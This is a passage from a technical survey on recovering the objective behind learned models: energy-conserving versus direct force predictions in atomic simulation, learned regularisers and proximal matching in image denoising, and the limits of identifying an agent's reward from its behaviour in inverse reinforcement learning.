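On liquid water, the conservative model's average force error was 19.4 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 24.8 for a direct model with the same basic architecture and training data. Bigi and colleagues suggest this is partly because a conservative model takes a wider neighbourhood into account, since the force on an atom depends on the energies predicted for all the atoms around it. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), lower errors have sometimes been reported for direct models in other tests,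 plausibly because they can fit forces and energies separately.

The direct model has a much more serious problem that its average error does not show. In a simulation of isolated water, the total energy should stay constant, but the direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). At that rate, water at room temperature would pass its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not been trained on this dataset, heated the water about ten times as fast.

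The rotation that caused this was tiny. Bigi and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian's antisymmetric part relative to the whole. Squaring their figures gives the antisymmetric share used earlier for denoisers, which is 0.0016% for the direct water model and 0.02% for ORB. The denoiser DnCNN works well with a share of 0.4%. In image reconstruction, the measurements repeatedly correct the image, so small errors need not build up. An isolated simulation has no such correction, and each small amount of spurious work adds to the motion of the atoms. The harm from a missing objective therefore depends on both the size of the asymmetry and how the model is used.

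Simulators can remove excess heat with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds. A weak thermostat acting on each atom separately left the water 12.8 degrees too hot with the direct model and 51 degrees too hot with ORB. A strong one corrected the temperature but slowed the atoms' diffusion about fivefold. The simulation then had to run longer to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancelled the gain in speed. A thermostat acting on all the atoms together kept the average temperature right without this slowdown, but left the oxygen atoms about 14 degrees hotter than the hydrogen atoms.

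Finding stable structures was less of a problem. The least accurate direct model failed badly, but more accurate ones reached reasonable structures. Even with these, the remaining forces could fluctuate so much that it was hard to tell when to stop the search. Many minimisation algorithms also check that each step lowers the energy, which is impossible without an energy that matches the forces.

### Using direct forces without giving up the energy

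Bigi and colleagues conclude that energy conservation is hard to learn, monitor and correct for. Penalizing asymmetry in the Jacobian of the forces during training would require computing the whole Jacobian, which takes about three evaluations per atom. They recommend a hybrid model that can predict forces either directly or as the gradient of a predicted energy, which makes them conservative. The simulation uses direct forces at most steps and applies a correction from the conservative forces at every eighth step. The results were practically indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the simulation took about 20% longer than one using direct forces alone.

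Similarly, developers can save training time by first training a model to predict forces directly, then fine-tuning its energy output so that the gradient gives the right forces. In the tests on water, this gave the accuracy of a conservative model with much less training.

The same group has since become more optimistic about direct models. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, report that unconstrained models trained on large datasets can be both faster and more accurate than constrained ones. They argue that because true forces are conservative, a model's forces can deviate from conservative behaviour only as far as its predictions are wrong. But "unconstrained" can also mean that a model doesn't build in rotational symmetry, so the gain need not come from predicting forces directly instead of deriving them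 from an energy. Bigi and colleagues still recommend mixing direct and conservative forces for simulations of motion.

In 2026, most models still obtain forces by differentiating an energy, according to Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, but several of the most advanced predict forces directly in training, in use or both. The choice often depends on the application. *PFT* (2026), which fine-tunes models to predict the vibrations of crystals, uses only energy-conserving models. Vibrations depend on the second derivatives of the energy, which form a symmetric matrix. A direct model's matrix is not quite symmetric, though most vibration software corrects this automatically. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, direct forces are sufficient for some searches for stable structures, but not for simulations that depend on a constant total energy.

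### Which constraint is responsible for which cost

Using a scalar energy mainly adds computing time, because its gradient must be computed. Each prediction takes two to three times as long and training about three times as long, including for LPNs, which are also gradients. Image reconstruction loses almost no accuracy, and accuracy may even improve when the true answer is a gradient, as with forces. Accuracy clearly falls, however, on tasks whose ideal output contains rotation, such as Equilibrium Matching. Behavior Learning, whose blocks also add up to a scalar score, has nearly the same accuracy as a black-box energy model but takes longer to train.

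Requiring a network to be an exact proximal operator need not reduce its accuracy at removing Gaussian noise. In practice, LPNs have scored about 0.9 decibels below the best energies in denoising and 1.6 to 1.9 decibels below them on CT scans. Nobody has yet established how much of this gap comes from proximal matching, the difficulty of training deep networks with non-negative weights, or tuning. Better training might therefore close much of it.

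Requiring the regulariser to be convex lowers reconstruction accuracy, and better training is unlikely to close the gap. The gap is about half a decibel for small ridge regularisers, and up to 1.6 decibels between an ICNN and the best energies on CT scans. However, a convex regulariser trains in under an hour with almost any method, and the reconstruction has no poor local minima. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a hospital, but much less so for an agent that has to choose between two good options with a bad one in between.

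The added training time is the easiest drawback to reduce, because a developer can add the energy constraint after most of the training is done. For atoms, the developer can fine-tune a direct-force model into a conservative one. For images, the developer can fit an energy to a trained diffusion model. In both cases the final model is an exact gradient field.

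## Whether the recovered function is the right one and can be understood

A constrained network's lower accuracy and longer computing time are worth accepting only if the recovered function is useful. "Recoverable" can mean that the function determines the model's outputs, that it matches the distribution of the data, or that a person can learn something from it. None of these implies the others. For example, a learned proximal network (LPN) with random weights has an exact regulariser even though it has not been trained on any data.

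The architecture determines whether the recovered function is the model's own objective. LPNs and gradient-step denoisers give that objective exactly, while a function fitted after training only approximates it. Recovering a function that matches the data is harder, because the match also depends on the training loss, the noise level and the number of examples.

### The regulariser behind an average

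A denoiser trained on squared error approximates the posterior mean (the MMSE estimate). Gribonval (2011) proved in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* that, for Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is always the solution of a penalised least-squares problem. The regulariser in that problem is generally not the negative log-prior.

Tweedie's formula shows why. The posterior mean D(y) is the gradient of ψ(y) = ½|y|² + σ² log p_σ(y), where p_σ is the distribution of noisy images. Putting this ψ into the recovery formula gives

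R(D(y)) = −σ² log p_σ(y) − ½|y − D(y)|²

The right side depends on how common the noisy image is and how far the denoiser moves it. The prior probability of the clean image D(y) does not appear.

The two can disagree completely. For the earlier signal of −1 or +1, with noise of standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is tanh(y). A formula from Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, gives its regulariser as

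R(z) = ½(1 + z)log(1 + z) + ½(1 − z)log(1 − z) − ½z²

This is 0 at z = 0 and rises to 0.19 at −1 and +1, the only two values the signal takes. Reading R as a negative log-prior would therefore rank the values backwards, even though the network is optimal under its training loss. If the standard deviation is ½ and we write the misfit as |z − y|²/(2σ²), the last term becomes −2z². R then falls to −1.31 at −1 and +1, and the ranking is correct.

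A true negative log-prior would not change with the noise. Liu proves that for any prior confined to a bounded region, but not to a single point, no regulariser yields the posterior mean at two noise levels. In practice, reusing a regulariser at another noise level may do little harm. For the two-valued signal, using the regulariser for variance 2 at variance 3 raises the mean squared error by 0.0026, less than half a percent. Gaussian priors are an exception, because the posterior mean is also the most probable value. According to *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018), also by Gribonval and Nikolova, they are the only exception.

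The potential ψ of an LPN trained on squared error still contains correct information about the data, because ½|y|² − ψ(y) ranks noisy images correctly by probability.

### Proximal matching

To recover the prior itself, Fang and colleagues train the network to output the most probable clean image. Their proximal matching loss for a clean image x with n pixels and its noisy version y is

1 − (πγ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−|f(y) − x|²/γ²)

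The width γ sets how close the output f(y) must be to x to earn a reward. When γ is much larger than the error, the exponential is roughly 1 − |f(y) − x|²/γ², so minimising the loss is almost the same as minimising squared error. When γ is small, only outputs that match x almost exactly earn a significant reward.

For a fixed y, many clean images are possible. The average reward over these images is the posterior density, blurred with a Gaussian of variance γ²/2 in each direction and evaluated at f(y). The best output is therefore the peak of the blurred posterior. As γ shrinks, the blur disappears and the best output becomes the peak of the posterior itself, its mode.

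Fang and colleagues prove this for a bounded clean signal with a continuous density and Gaussian noise. Under these conditions, the function that minimises the limit of the expected loss as γ falls to zero equals the posterior mode for almost every y. This is the proximal operator of −σ² log p, where p is the prior. Because the density is continuous, the blurred posterior approaches the true one at every point, and because the signal is bounded, the limit and the average over y can be exchanged. The theorem uses a limit because no single loss is minimised by the mode for every distribution.

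The Laplace test, where the correct regulariser is |x|, shows how much the loss matters. The table gives the ideal outputs for each loss, calculated from the Laplace density with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Training loss | Estimate | Output for input 1 | Output for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.50 | 2.03 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.43 | 2.01 |
| Proximal matching, γ near 0 | Mode | 0 | 2 |

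When the network is trained on squared error, the slope of its implied regulariser (input minus output) is 0.50 at 0.50 and 0.97 at 2.03, while |x| has slope 1 at both. The regulariser is nearly right for large values but has a rounded bottom where |x| has a sharp corner. It would therefore not favour exact zeros, and favouring them is the main reason for using |x|. Fang and colleagues started with the network trained on absolute error and lowered γ in stages from 0.5 to 0.1, and the recovered function moved steadily closer to |x|.

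### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem assumes infinite data, a width that shrinks to zero and a free choice of f. Real training meets none of these assumptions, and its departures from them interact.

Fang and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for discrete distributions, in which the best function outputs the most probable of the possible clean images. If the only possible images are those in a finite training set, all equally likely, the most probable one is the nearest to y. A sufficiently flexible network trained with a vanishing width would therefore return the nearest training image. A positive width and a limited architecture prevent this, so the network's ability to generalise depends on things the theorem leaves out.

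A very small width γ is also impractical for images. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image is off by about γ, the squared distance |f(y) − x|² is about 784γ², and the reward is e⁻⁷⁸⁴ times that of a perfect match, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic. Training needs a much larger width. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, Fang and colleagues started at 17.92 and halved the width every 5,000 steps, ending at 2.24. This final width corresponds to a typical error of 0.08 per pixel, compared with noise of 0.1. A good denoiser's errors are well below 0.08, and for errors that small the loss is close to squared error. The digit network therefore probably approximates something nearer to the mean than to the mode, although the two differ less when there is little noise.

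Both tests also violate the assumptions about the data. The Laplace distribution is unbounded, and the digits have corner pixels that are always black, so they have no continuous density. The method still works on the Laplace distribution, which suggests that the data need not be bounded.

The architecture can affect whether a network learns even a simple target. *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators* tests a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 below zero and 2 above it. With noise of standard deviation 1, the correct proximal operator multiplies negative inputs by 1/2 and positive inputs by 4/5. An ordinary LPN trained by proximal matching with γ = 0.1 learned neither this operator nor the correct log-prior. A version whose output always doubles when its input doubles learned both. The designers knew to build in this symmetry because they already knew the correct answer.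 It forces the regulariser to quadruple when the input doubles, which is true for this distribution but not for |x|.

### What stays undetermined

Even with perfect proximal matching, the learned regulariser equals σ² times the negative log-prior, plus an unknown constant, where σ is the noise level used in training. To compare the log-probabilities of two images, an analyst must therefore divide the difference in their regulariser values by σ². If σ = 0.1, a difference of 0.05 in the regulariser means a difference of 5 in log-probability, so the image with the lower value is about 150 times as likely as the other. Without knowing σ, the analyst could rank the images but not say how much more likely one is.

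The recovered penalty is also uncertain between clusters of data. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* shows that, with two narrow clusters, the posterior mode jumps from one to the other as the measurement crosses the midpoint, while the mean can change smoothly. For the signal that is either −1 or +1, the mode is the sign of y at every noise level. No input produces 0, so the denoiser does not determine the penalty there, as with hard thresholding. The recovery procedure gives the lowest penalty consistent with the denoiser, which is only ½ higher at 0 than at −1 and +1. With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, this would make 0 about 61% as likely as +1, although its true probability is zero. With σ = 0.1, the same ½ becomes a difference of 50 in log-probability, so 0 looks practically impossible.

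If two images are a distance d apart, the recovered penalty at their midpoint exceeds the average of their penalties by at most d²/8. The recovered penalty may therefore be far too low for an implausible image that lies between two familiar kinds.

### Checking the digit regulariser

Fang and colleagues also evaluated the digit regulariser on 100 test digits after adding increasing amounts of noise or blur. Both raised the penalty, as blending digits had.

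These checks are reasonable, but a function could pass them without distinguishing digits from other black-and-white images. One example is a penalty equal to the sum of x²(1 − x)² over all pixels, where x is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The penalty is zero for a purely black-and-white picture and positive for one with greys. Noise, blur and blending all turn black and white pixels grey, so all three would raise it. But the penalty would also be zero for a random pattern of black and white dots. A stronger test would compare real digits with letters or scrambled digits that have the same number of white pixels.

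### Energies that miss the balance between clusters

Energy functions trained by score matching have a related weakness, because the method fits the gradient of the log-density only where there are data. If the data form two separate clusters, the gradient determines the shape of the density within each cluster but not how much of the total probability each cluster holds. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) notes that any reweighting of fully disconnected components fits equally well under score matching.

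Suppose that 80% of the data come from a normal distribution centred at −5 and 20% from one centred at +5, both with standard deviation 1. The correct energy is lower at −5 than at +5 by log 4, or about 1.39. A model that gives the two clusters equal weight has the same energy at both centres. Its gradient differs noticeably from the correct one only near the midpoint, and only about 3 data points in a million lie within half a unit of it. A training set of 100,000 examples will probably contain none. The wrong model's average squared error in the gradient is about 0.000005, compared with an average squared gradient of about 1. Nobody would notice this error in a training curve, but the model treats the clusters as equally common when one is four times as common as the other.

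Neural networks make this mistake in practice. In *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (2022), a small network fitted to a mixture of two well-separated normal distributions learned their shapes almost perfectly but got their relative weights wrong. When the two were close together, it learned the whole mixture. Matching higher derivatives does not help, according to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), which proposes a classification loss for training energy-based models.

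Noise can help because it spreads the clusters until they overlap but leaves their weights unchanged. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* that diffusion models can generate clusters in the right proportions because they also learn the gradients at high noise levels. For mixtures of normal distributions under mild conditions, they prove that a small total training error implies a small error in the weights. However, a poorly chosen set of noise levels can weaken this effect.

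Even then, the energy at the lowest noise level may give the wrong balance between clusters, because a sample settles into a cluster while there is still a lot of noise. Comparing clusters at a noise level where they overlap is safer.

LPNs can have this problem too. In the example above, with noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal denoiser switches clusters at an input of about 0.28, whereas it would switch at 0 if the weights were equal. Only about one noisy input in 8,000 falls between these two points, so the training data contain little evidence of where to switch. This would matter a lot if the clusters were two courses of action and the analyst wanted to know which one a system favours.

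### Scores and reasons

People can also learn very little from a correct function. Suppose an LPN with 4 million parameters gives a patient's scan an unusually high penalty. The cause could be a metal implant, a rare disease or a new scanner. The regulariser's slope shows how much each pixel affects the penalty, but not which of these is the cause.

The ridge regularisers that Hertrich and colleagues tested are much easier to understand than an LPN. They have only 64 small filters and one shared penalty curve, so an analyst can plot every part. The filters don't respond to uniform brightness, so brightening an image evenly doesn't change the penalty, except perhaps near the borders. With an LPN, the analyst would have to check this property one image at a time.

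The curves also show a plausible reason why the weakly convex version gives better reconstructions than the convex one. The convex version's penalty keeps growing as an edge gets sharper, while the weakly convex version's levels off beyond a certain response, so it penalises a very sharp edge no more than a moderately sharp one. Anyone can see this difference by looking at the formula. However, the ridge regularisers are readable because they describe only simple local patterns, not anything a doctor would recognise as an organ or a tumour.

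A function can be readable without being right, as the one-line formula for the two-valued signal and the utility blocks fitted to housing data both show.

### A practical test on unfamiliar images

A score without reasons could still be used to flag data unlike the data a model was trained on. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* tests a related idea with an LPN trained only on handwritten zeros. The researchers simulated CT scans of ten examples of each digit, using 11, 22 or 33 viewing angles. Even 33 angles gave fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so the reconstruction had to rely on the learned prior. They repeated each scan ten times with different random measurements and recorded how much the reconstructions varied.

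Reconstructions of zeros varied less than those of other digits and were more accurate. The difference was largest with 11 angles, where the prior has the most influence. For every digit, including those it was not trained on, the network still improved on a standard reconstruction without a prior. A hospital could use the same check by reconstructing a scan from several subsets of its angles and taking more measurements if the results disagree. It would not need examples of unfamiliar images in advance.

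The researchers call the experiment preliminary. They warn that the check might flag a familiar image because it is noisier than usual, and would miss an unfamiliar feature that does not affect the measurements. They also trained the network only on zeros, which may be easier to reconstruct consistently than other digits. Training a second network on sevens would help rule this out.

The study supports LPNs as priors, but it is weak evidence that recovering an objective is useful. The alarm uses only the variation between reconstructions, which an engineer could measure with any denoiser. The researchers did not test whether the recovered regulariser gives unfamiliar digits a higher penalty, although an LPN makes that comparison possible.

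## Whether a policy can be built to reveal its reward

A denoiser produces one output for each input, and its regulariser scores that output. An agent, by contrast, acts repeatedly and observes the result each time, so each choice can reflect both immediate gains and expected later ones. The function to recover is therefore the reward r(s, a), the agent's immediate gain from taking action a in state s. Economists and control engineers asked when behaviour has a hidden objective long before anyone trained neural networks to act, and much of what they found also applies to these networks.

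### When demand comes from a utility function

Suppose a consumer with income m faces prices p₁, …, pₙ and buys a quantity ξᵢ of each good i. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

σᵢⱼ = ∂ξᵢ/∂pⱼ + ξⱼ ∂ξᵢ/∂m

The first term is the effect of good j's price on purchases of good i. A higher price also makes the consumer poorer, and the second term cancels this effect by returning just enough income to afford the old purchases. Hurwicz and Uzawa proved in 1971 that a utility function generates the demand if this matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite at all prices and incomes. They also assumed that the consumer spends the whole budget and that demand is differentiable, with a bounded response to income. Border (2003) sets out the proof in *The “Integrability Problem”*. Aguiar and Serrano (2022) note that symmetry is also necessary when smooth demand comes from maximising utility. Hosoya extends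 the equivalence to some demand functions with corners.

This is the Jacobian test applied to consumer demand. Let e(p) be the smallest income that keeps the consumer at a fixed level of utility when prices are p. A tiny rise in the price of one good raises e by that rise times the quantity bought, so demand is the gradient of e. The Slutsky matrix contains the second derivatives of e, so it must be symmetric. It is also negative semidefinite, because e is a minimum of linear functions of the prices and is therefore concave.

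For example, suppose someone buys 10 − 2p₁ − p₂ units of tea and 10 + p₁ − 2p₂ units of coffee, and spends the remaining income on other things. The Slutsky entries for tea and coffee have rows (−2, −1) and (1, −2), which is the earlier rotating map g with its sign reversed. Both prices start at 1. Tea then rises to 2, coffee rises to 2, tea falls back to 1, and coffee falls back to 1. Keeping the consumer equally well off through these steps takes income changes of 6, 9, −5 and −8, which add up to 2. The consumer would therefore need 2 more than before to be just as well off at the original prices, which is impossible under any utility function.

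When the test succeeds, Border recovers the utility by integrating demand to find e, then ranking each purchase by the income that would leave the consumer equally well off at fixed reference prices. For example, a consumer who always spends a share α of income on the first of two goods maximises x₁^α · x₂^(1−α), up to a constant factor. Any increasing function of this utility gives the same demand, so the method recovers the order of the consumer's preferences but not their strength. It also requires knowing what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, because one purchase at one budget is compatible with a huge range of utilities.

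### Kalman's inverse problem

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed a similar problem for systems that change over time: given a control law, find every cost function for which it is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control and a quadratic cost. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, use a version that allows several controls. The state x moves to Ax + Bu plus noise, the controller sets u = Kx, and the cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The controller is optimal for some cost of this kind if there are matrices P, Q and R that satisfy

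Q + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0

RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0

with P and Q positive semidefinite and R positive definite. For a known K, both equations are linear in P, Q and R, so a standard convex solver can decide whether a solution exists.

With one state and one control, the test reduces to a single equation. If the next state is x + u and the controller sets u = −kx, the equation is Q/R = k²/(1 − k). A controller that halves the distance to zero at every step has k = ½, so it is optimal if Q, the weight on squared deviation, is half of R, the weight on squared effort. A controller with k = 1.5 overshoots zero at every step and ends up half as far away on the other side. It is stable, but Q/R would have to be −4.5, so no quadratic cost of the allowed kind makes it optimal.

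With more states, a controller that passes the test can be optimal for many costs. Take a cart with position x and velocity v, where each step adds v to the position and u to the velocity. The controller u = −¼x − v is optimal for the cost

¼x² + v² + u²

and also for

¼x² + xv + 1.5v² + u²

The two costs differ by xv + ½v², which makes the second, unlike the first, appear to penalize moving away from zero. This term is exactly half the change in squared position from one step to the next. Over a long run these changes cancel, so they add nothing to the average cost of any controller that keeps the cart within bounds. The same kind of cancellation causes most of the trouble for learned policies.

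Palan and colleagues use the equations to improve a controller fitted to an expert's demonstrations. Their algorithm alternates between fitting K to the data and adjusting P, Q and R, but it may settle on a poor solution because the combined problem is not convex. In tests on random systems with four states and two controls, ordinary fitting sometimes produced controllers with infinite cost when there were few demonstrations, whereas the constrained fits always had finite cost. Palan and colleagues warn that Q and R may not approach the expert's true values even if the fitted K is exactly right.

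The constraint also assumes that the expert is optimal for some quadratic cost. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) points out that the constraint can bias the fit if the expert is not. For example, given demonstrations from the overshooting controller, the constrained method would have to return a k below 1.

### Networks that score actions

Most learned agents do not store a reward. Many instead store an action value Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The total multiplies rewards one step later by a discount factor γ, rewards two steps later by γ², and so on. Amos and colleagues use −Q as the energy in their convex networks for agents, and each training update moves Q(s, a) towards

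r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′.

Anyone can evaluate such an agent's objective, but Q combines the immediate reward with the rewards the agent expects afterwards. If a robot gives a high score to walking towards a door, Q alone doesn't show whether the robot values the walk or something behind the door.

An analyst who knows γ and how actions change the state can try to recover the reward by computing Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected value of the best next action. This works if training has made Q consistent across states, but an agent can make the same choices without that consistency. Adding any function c(s) to Q shifts the value of every action in a state equally, so the agent's choices stay the same, but the computed reward changes by c(s) − γE[c(s′)].

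Later work uses convexity for other purposes. *Convex Is Back* (2025) concerns agents that cannot observe their state and track a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the possible states. The expected reward of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, and the value of the best plan is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is always convex. Requiring convexity therefore excludes no correct value function, but it constrains the value of a belief and does not isolate the reward either. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses convex networks to correct the actions of controllers for a simulated chemical reactor, but the controllers' action-value network is an ordinary one.

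*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) drops the convexity requirement and lets any network supply the energy. The agent samples actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets the weight on variety, measured by the entropy of the actions, relative to reward. The agent can favour both sides of the obstacle in the earlier example, which a convex energy rules out.

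These probabilities are easy to compute when the list of actions is short. With continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, exact sampling is infeasible, so Haarnoja and colleagues train a second network to turn random noise into suitable actions. Because this second network controls the robot, the energy is the agent's exact objective only if the network samples from it perfectly.

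### One policy and many rewards

A soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, as Haarnoja and colleagues' agent is meant to do. With α = 1, three equations define it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the entropy of future actions. The logarithm of the third equation is log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q by the first equation and rearranging gives

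r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Computing the reward from the policy with this formula also requires V, and the policy places no restriction on V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if every action has positive probability, then for any function V the formula gives a reward that makes π soft-optimal, with V as its value function.

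This is because, for any V, defining r by the formula makes r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] equal to log π(a|s) + V(s). The exponentials add up to exp V(s) over all actions, because the probabilities add up to 1, so V satisfies the second equation. Cao and colleagues show that no other function does when γ is below 1. Counting leads to the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n of the reward's numbers free, one for each state.

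Suppose an agent has two states, A and B, two actions, "stay" and "switch", and a discount factor of 0.9. It switches 80% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. The table shows two of the rewards that produce exactly this policy.

| Choice of V | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| V(A) = 0, V(B) = 10 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.31 | 9.31 |

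Under the first reward, the agent switches from A because switching earns more immediate reward than the other action. Under the second, switching from A earns by far the lowest immediate reward of any action, and the agent does it only to reach B, where it earns 9.31 for returning. Because both rewards lead to the same policy, whether the agent values an action for itself or only as a means to something else cannot be determined from this policy.

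The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the mechanism jams, so that both actions in A leave the agent in A. An agent with the first reward would still choose "switch" 80% of the time. An agent with the second would choose it about once in 2,000 attempts, because the action still carries a penalty of 9.22 and no longer moves the agent out of A.

This prediction assumes that 9 units of the cost come from the action itself. If they come from arriving in B instead, they don't apply when the switch jams, and the two agents behave alike. The added term V(s) − γV(s′) is then an example of what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999. They proved that such shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The added term is the discounted counterpart of the term that cancelled in the cart's cost.

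*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to very general spaces. For a fixed environment, the reward is still identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to events that never happen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this limit comes from the model rather than from any particular estimator, so better algorithms or more data from the same environment won't remove it.

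### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that behaviour is weak evidence of reward. If every action in every state earns the same amount, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. In their setting, the reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

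| What the analyst knows | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The action values Q | How an action's reward divides among its possible next states |
| A soft-optimal policy | The same division, and any potential V |
| A policy that uses all the optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy choices between short stretches of behaviour | Nothing about transitions that can occur |

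The last row assumes a judge whose mistakes follow a known formula and become more common when the two options are close in value. How much worse one option is can then be calculated from how often the judge picks it. If the judge never made mistakes, the choices would show only the ranking. The result depends heavily on the formula being right.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who only wants to copy an agent in its present environment can use either row of the two-state table, but an auditor who wants to predict what the agent will do elsewhere needs to know which reward the agent has.

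Even the action values may not be enough for that. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome X or Y with equal chance. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes give the press the same action value as rewards of 10 for X and −8 for Y, since both average 1. If the button always leads to Y in a new environment, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old action values perfectly can give any expected reward.

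All of these results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and show that every reward is compatible with every policy if the planner is unknown. Three extreme explanations always fit:

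- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The agent earns 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and it greedily maximises immediate reward.
- The agent has the opposite reward and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude these three extreme ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the extreme explanations are among the simplest, because each takes only a few instructions once the policy is known. A realistic account of a person, with sensible goals and a list of biases, takes a much longer program. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner's response to it adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can barely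 distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

Their argument is about people, whose planner nobody designed. It is weaker for an agent whose developers wrote the planner, since they know whether it maximises or minimises reward. But it applies again if the planner is a trained network or if an analyst assumes the wrong planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard assumptions about behaviour are wrong in most applications. In the two-state example, an analyst who wrongly assumed that the agent ignores the future would always infer the first row of the table, up to a constant in each state, even if the second row were true. Cao and colleagues observe that many popular methods tacitly make this assumption.

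### Observing the agent in different circumstances

The economist could recover the consumer's utility, up to its scale, because they knew what the consumer would buy at many prices. The equivalent for an agent is to observe how it acts in several environments or with several discount factors.

The jammed switch shows how this works. When both actions in A lead to the same state, the future cannot affect the choice between them. The logarithm of the odds of switching is therefore the difference between the two rewards. If the agent switches once in 2,000 attempts, this difference is about −7.6. In the original environment, the odds of switching were 4 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.39, and they included the effect of the future:

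1.39 = −7.61 + 0.9(V(B) − V(A))

So V(B) − V(A) is 10, and the second row of the table is correct, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. If the agent had kept switching 80% of the time, the same calculation would have given a difference of zero, and the first row would have been correct.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two soft-optimal policies for the same reward, under different transitions or discount factors, identify that reward up to a constant if the two situations differ enough. Whether they differ enough depends on a set of linear equations, which an analyst can check in advance. In problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, two different discount factors are always enough.

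The algorithm was tested on a random problem with ten states and five actions, starting from six random points. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, it found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When it was also given the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it found the true reward from every start, up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

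This test used exact policies. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from behaviour, and estimating the probability of an action that the agent takes once in 2,000 attempts requires many thousands of observations. Errors are also magnified when the situations are similar to each other. In the two-state example, the equations for the value differences have a determinant equal to the gap between the discount factors, so a small error in the policy would be magnified far more with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 than with 0.90 and 0.25.

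A known deadline can replace the second environment. With one step left, a soft-optimal agent's behaviour depends only on the immediate reward and the final reward. With more steps left, it also depends on the rewards in between, so the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches separates the immediate reward from future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies a reward that does not change over time, up to a constant, if the final reward is known and the agent's actions give it enough control over which states it visits. In the two-state example, two steps are enough.

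Full identification may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing an agent in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees that the learned reward transfers to new environments, although the reward may remain partly unknown. Learning rewards is harder when other agents are involved, because their policies are part of each agent's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a single fixed pair of policies can make exact recovery impossible. Its goal is therefore a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, but it shows that a fixed pair can be insufficient even for that.

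A bigger problem for trained networks is that all of these methods assume the agent plans afresh in each situation. A consumer reconsiders what to buy when a price changes, but a network that has memorised "switch 80% of the time in A" will keep doing so after the mechanism jams. The calculation above will then return the first reward, whatever reward the developers used in training. Retraining the network in the second environment avoids this, but produces a different network, which may have learned a different objective. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observing more environments does not help if the agent's planner is unknown, since a suitably strange planner can explain the new behaviour too.

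### Restricting the reward

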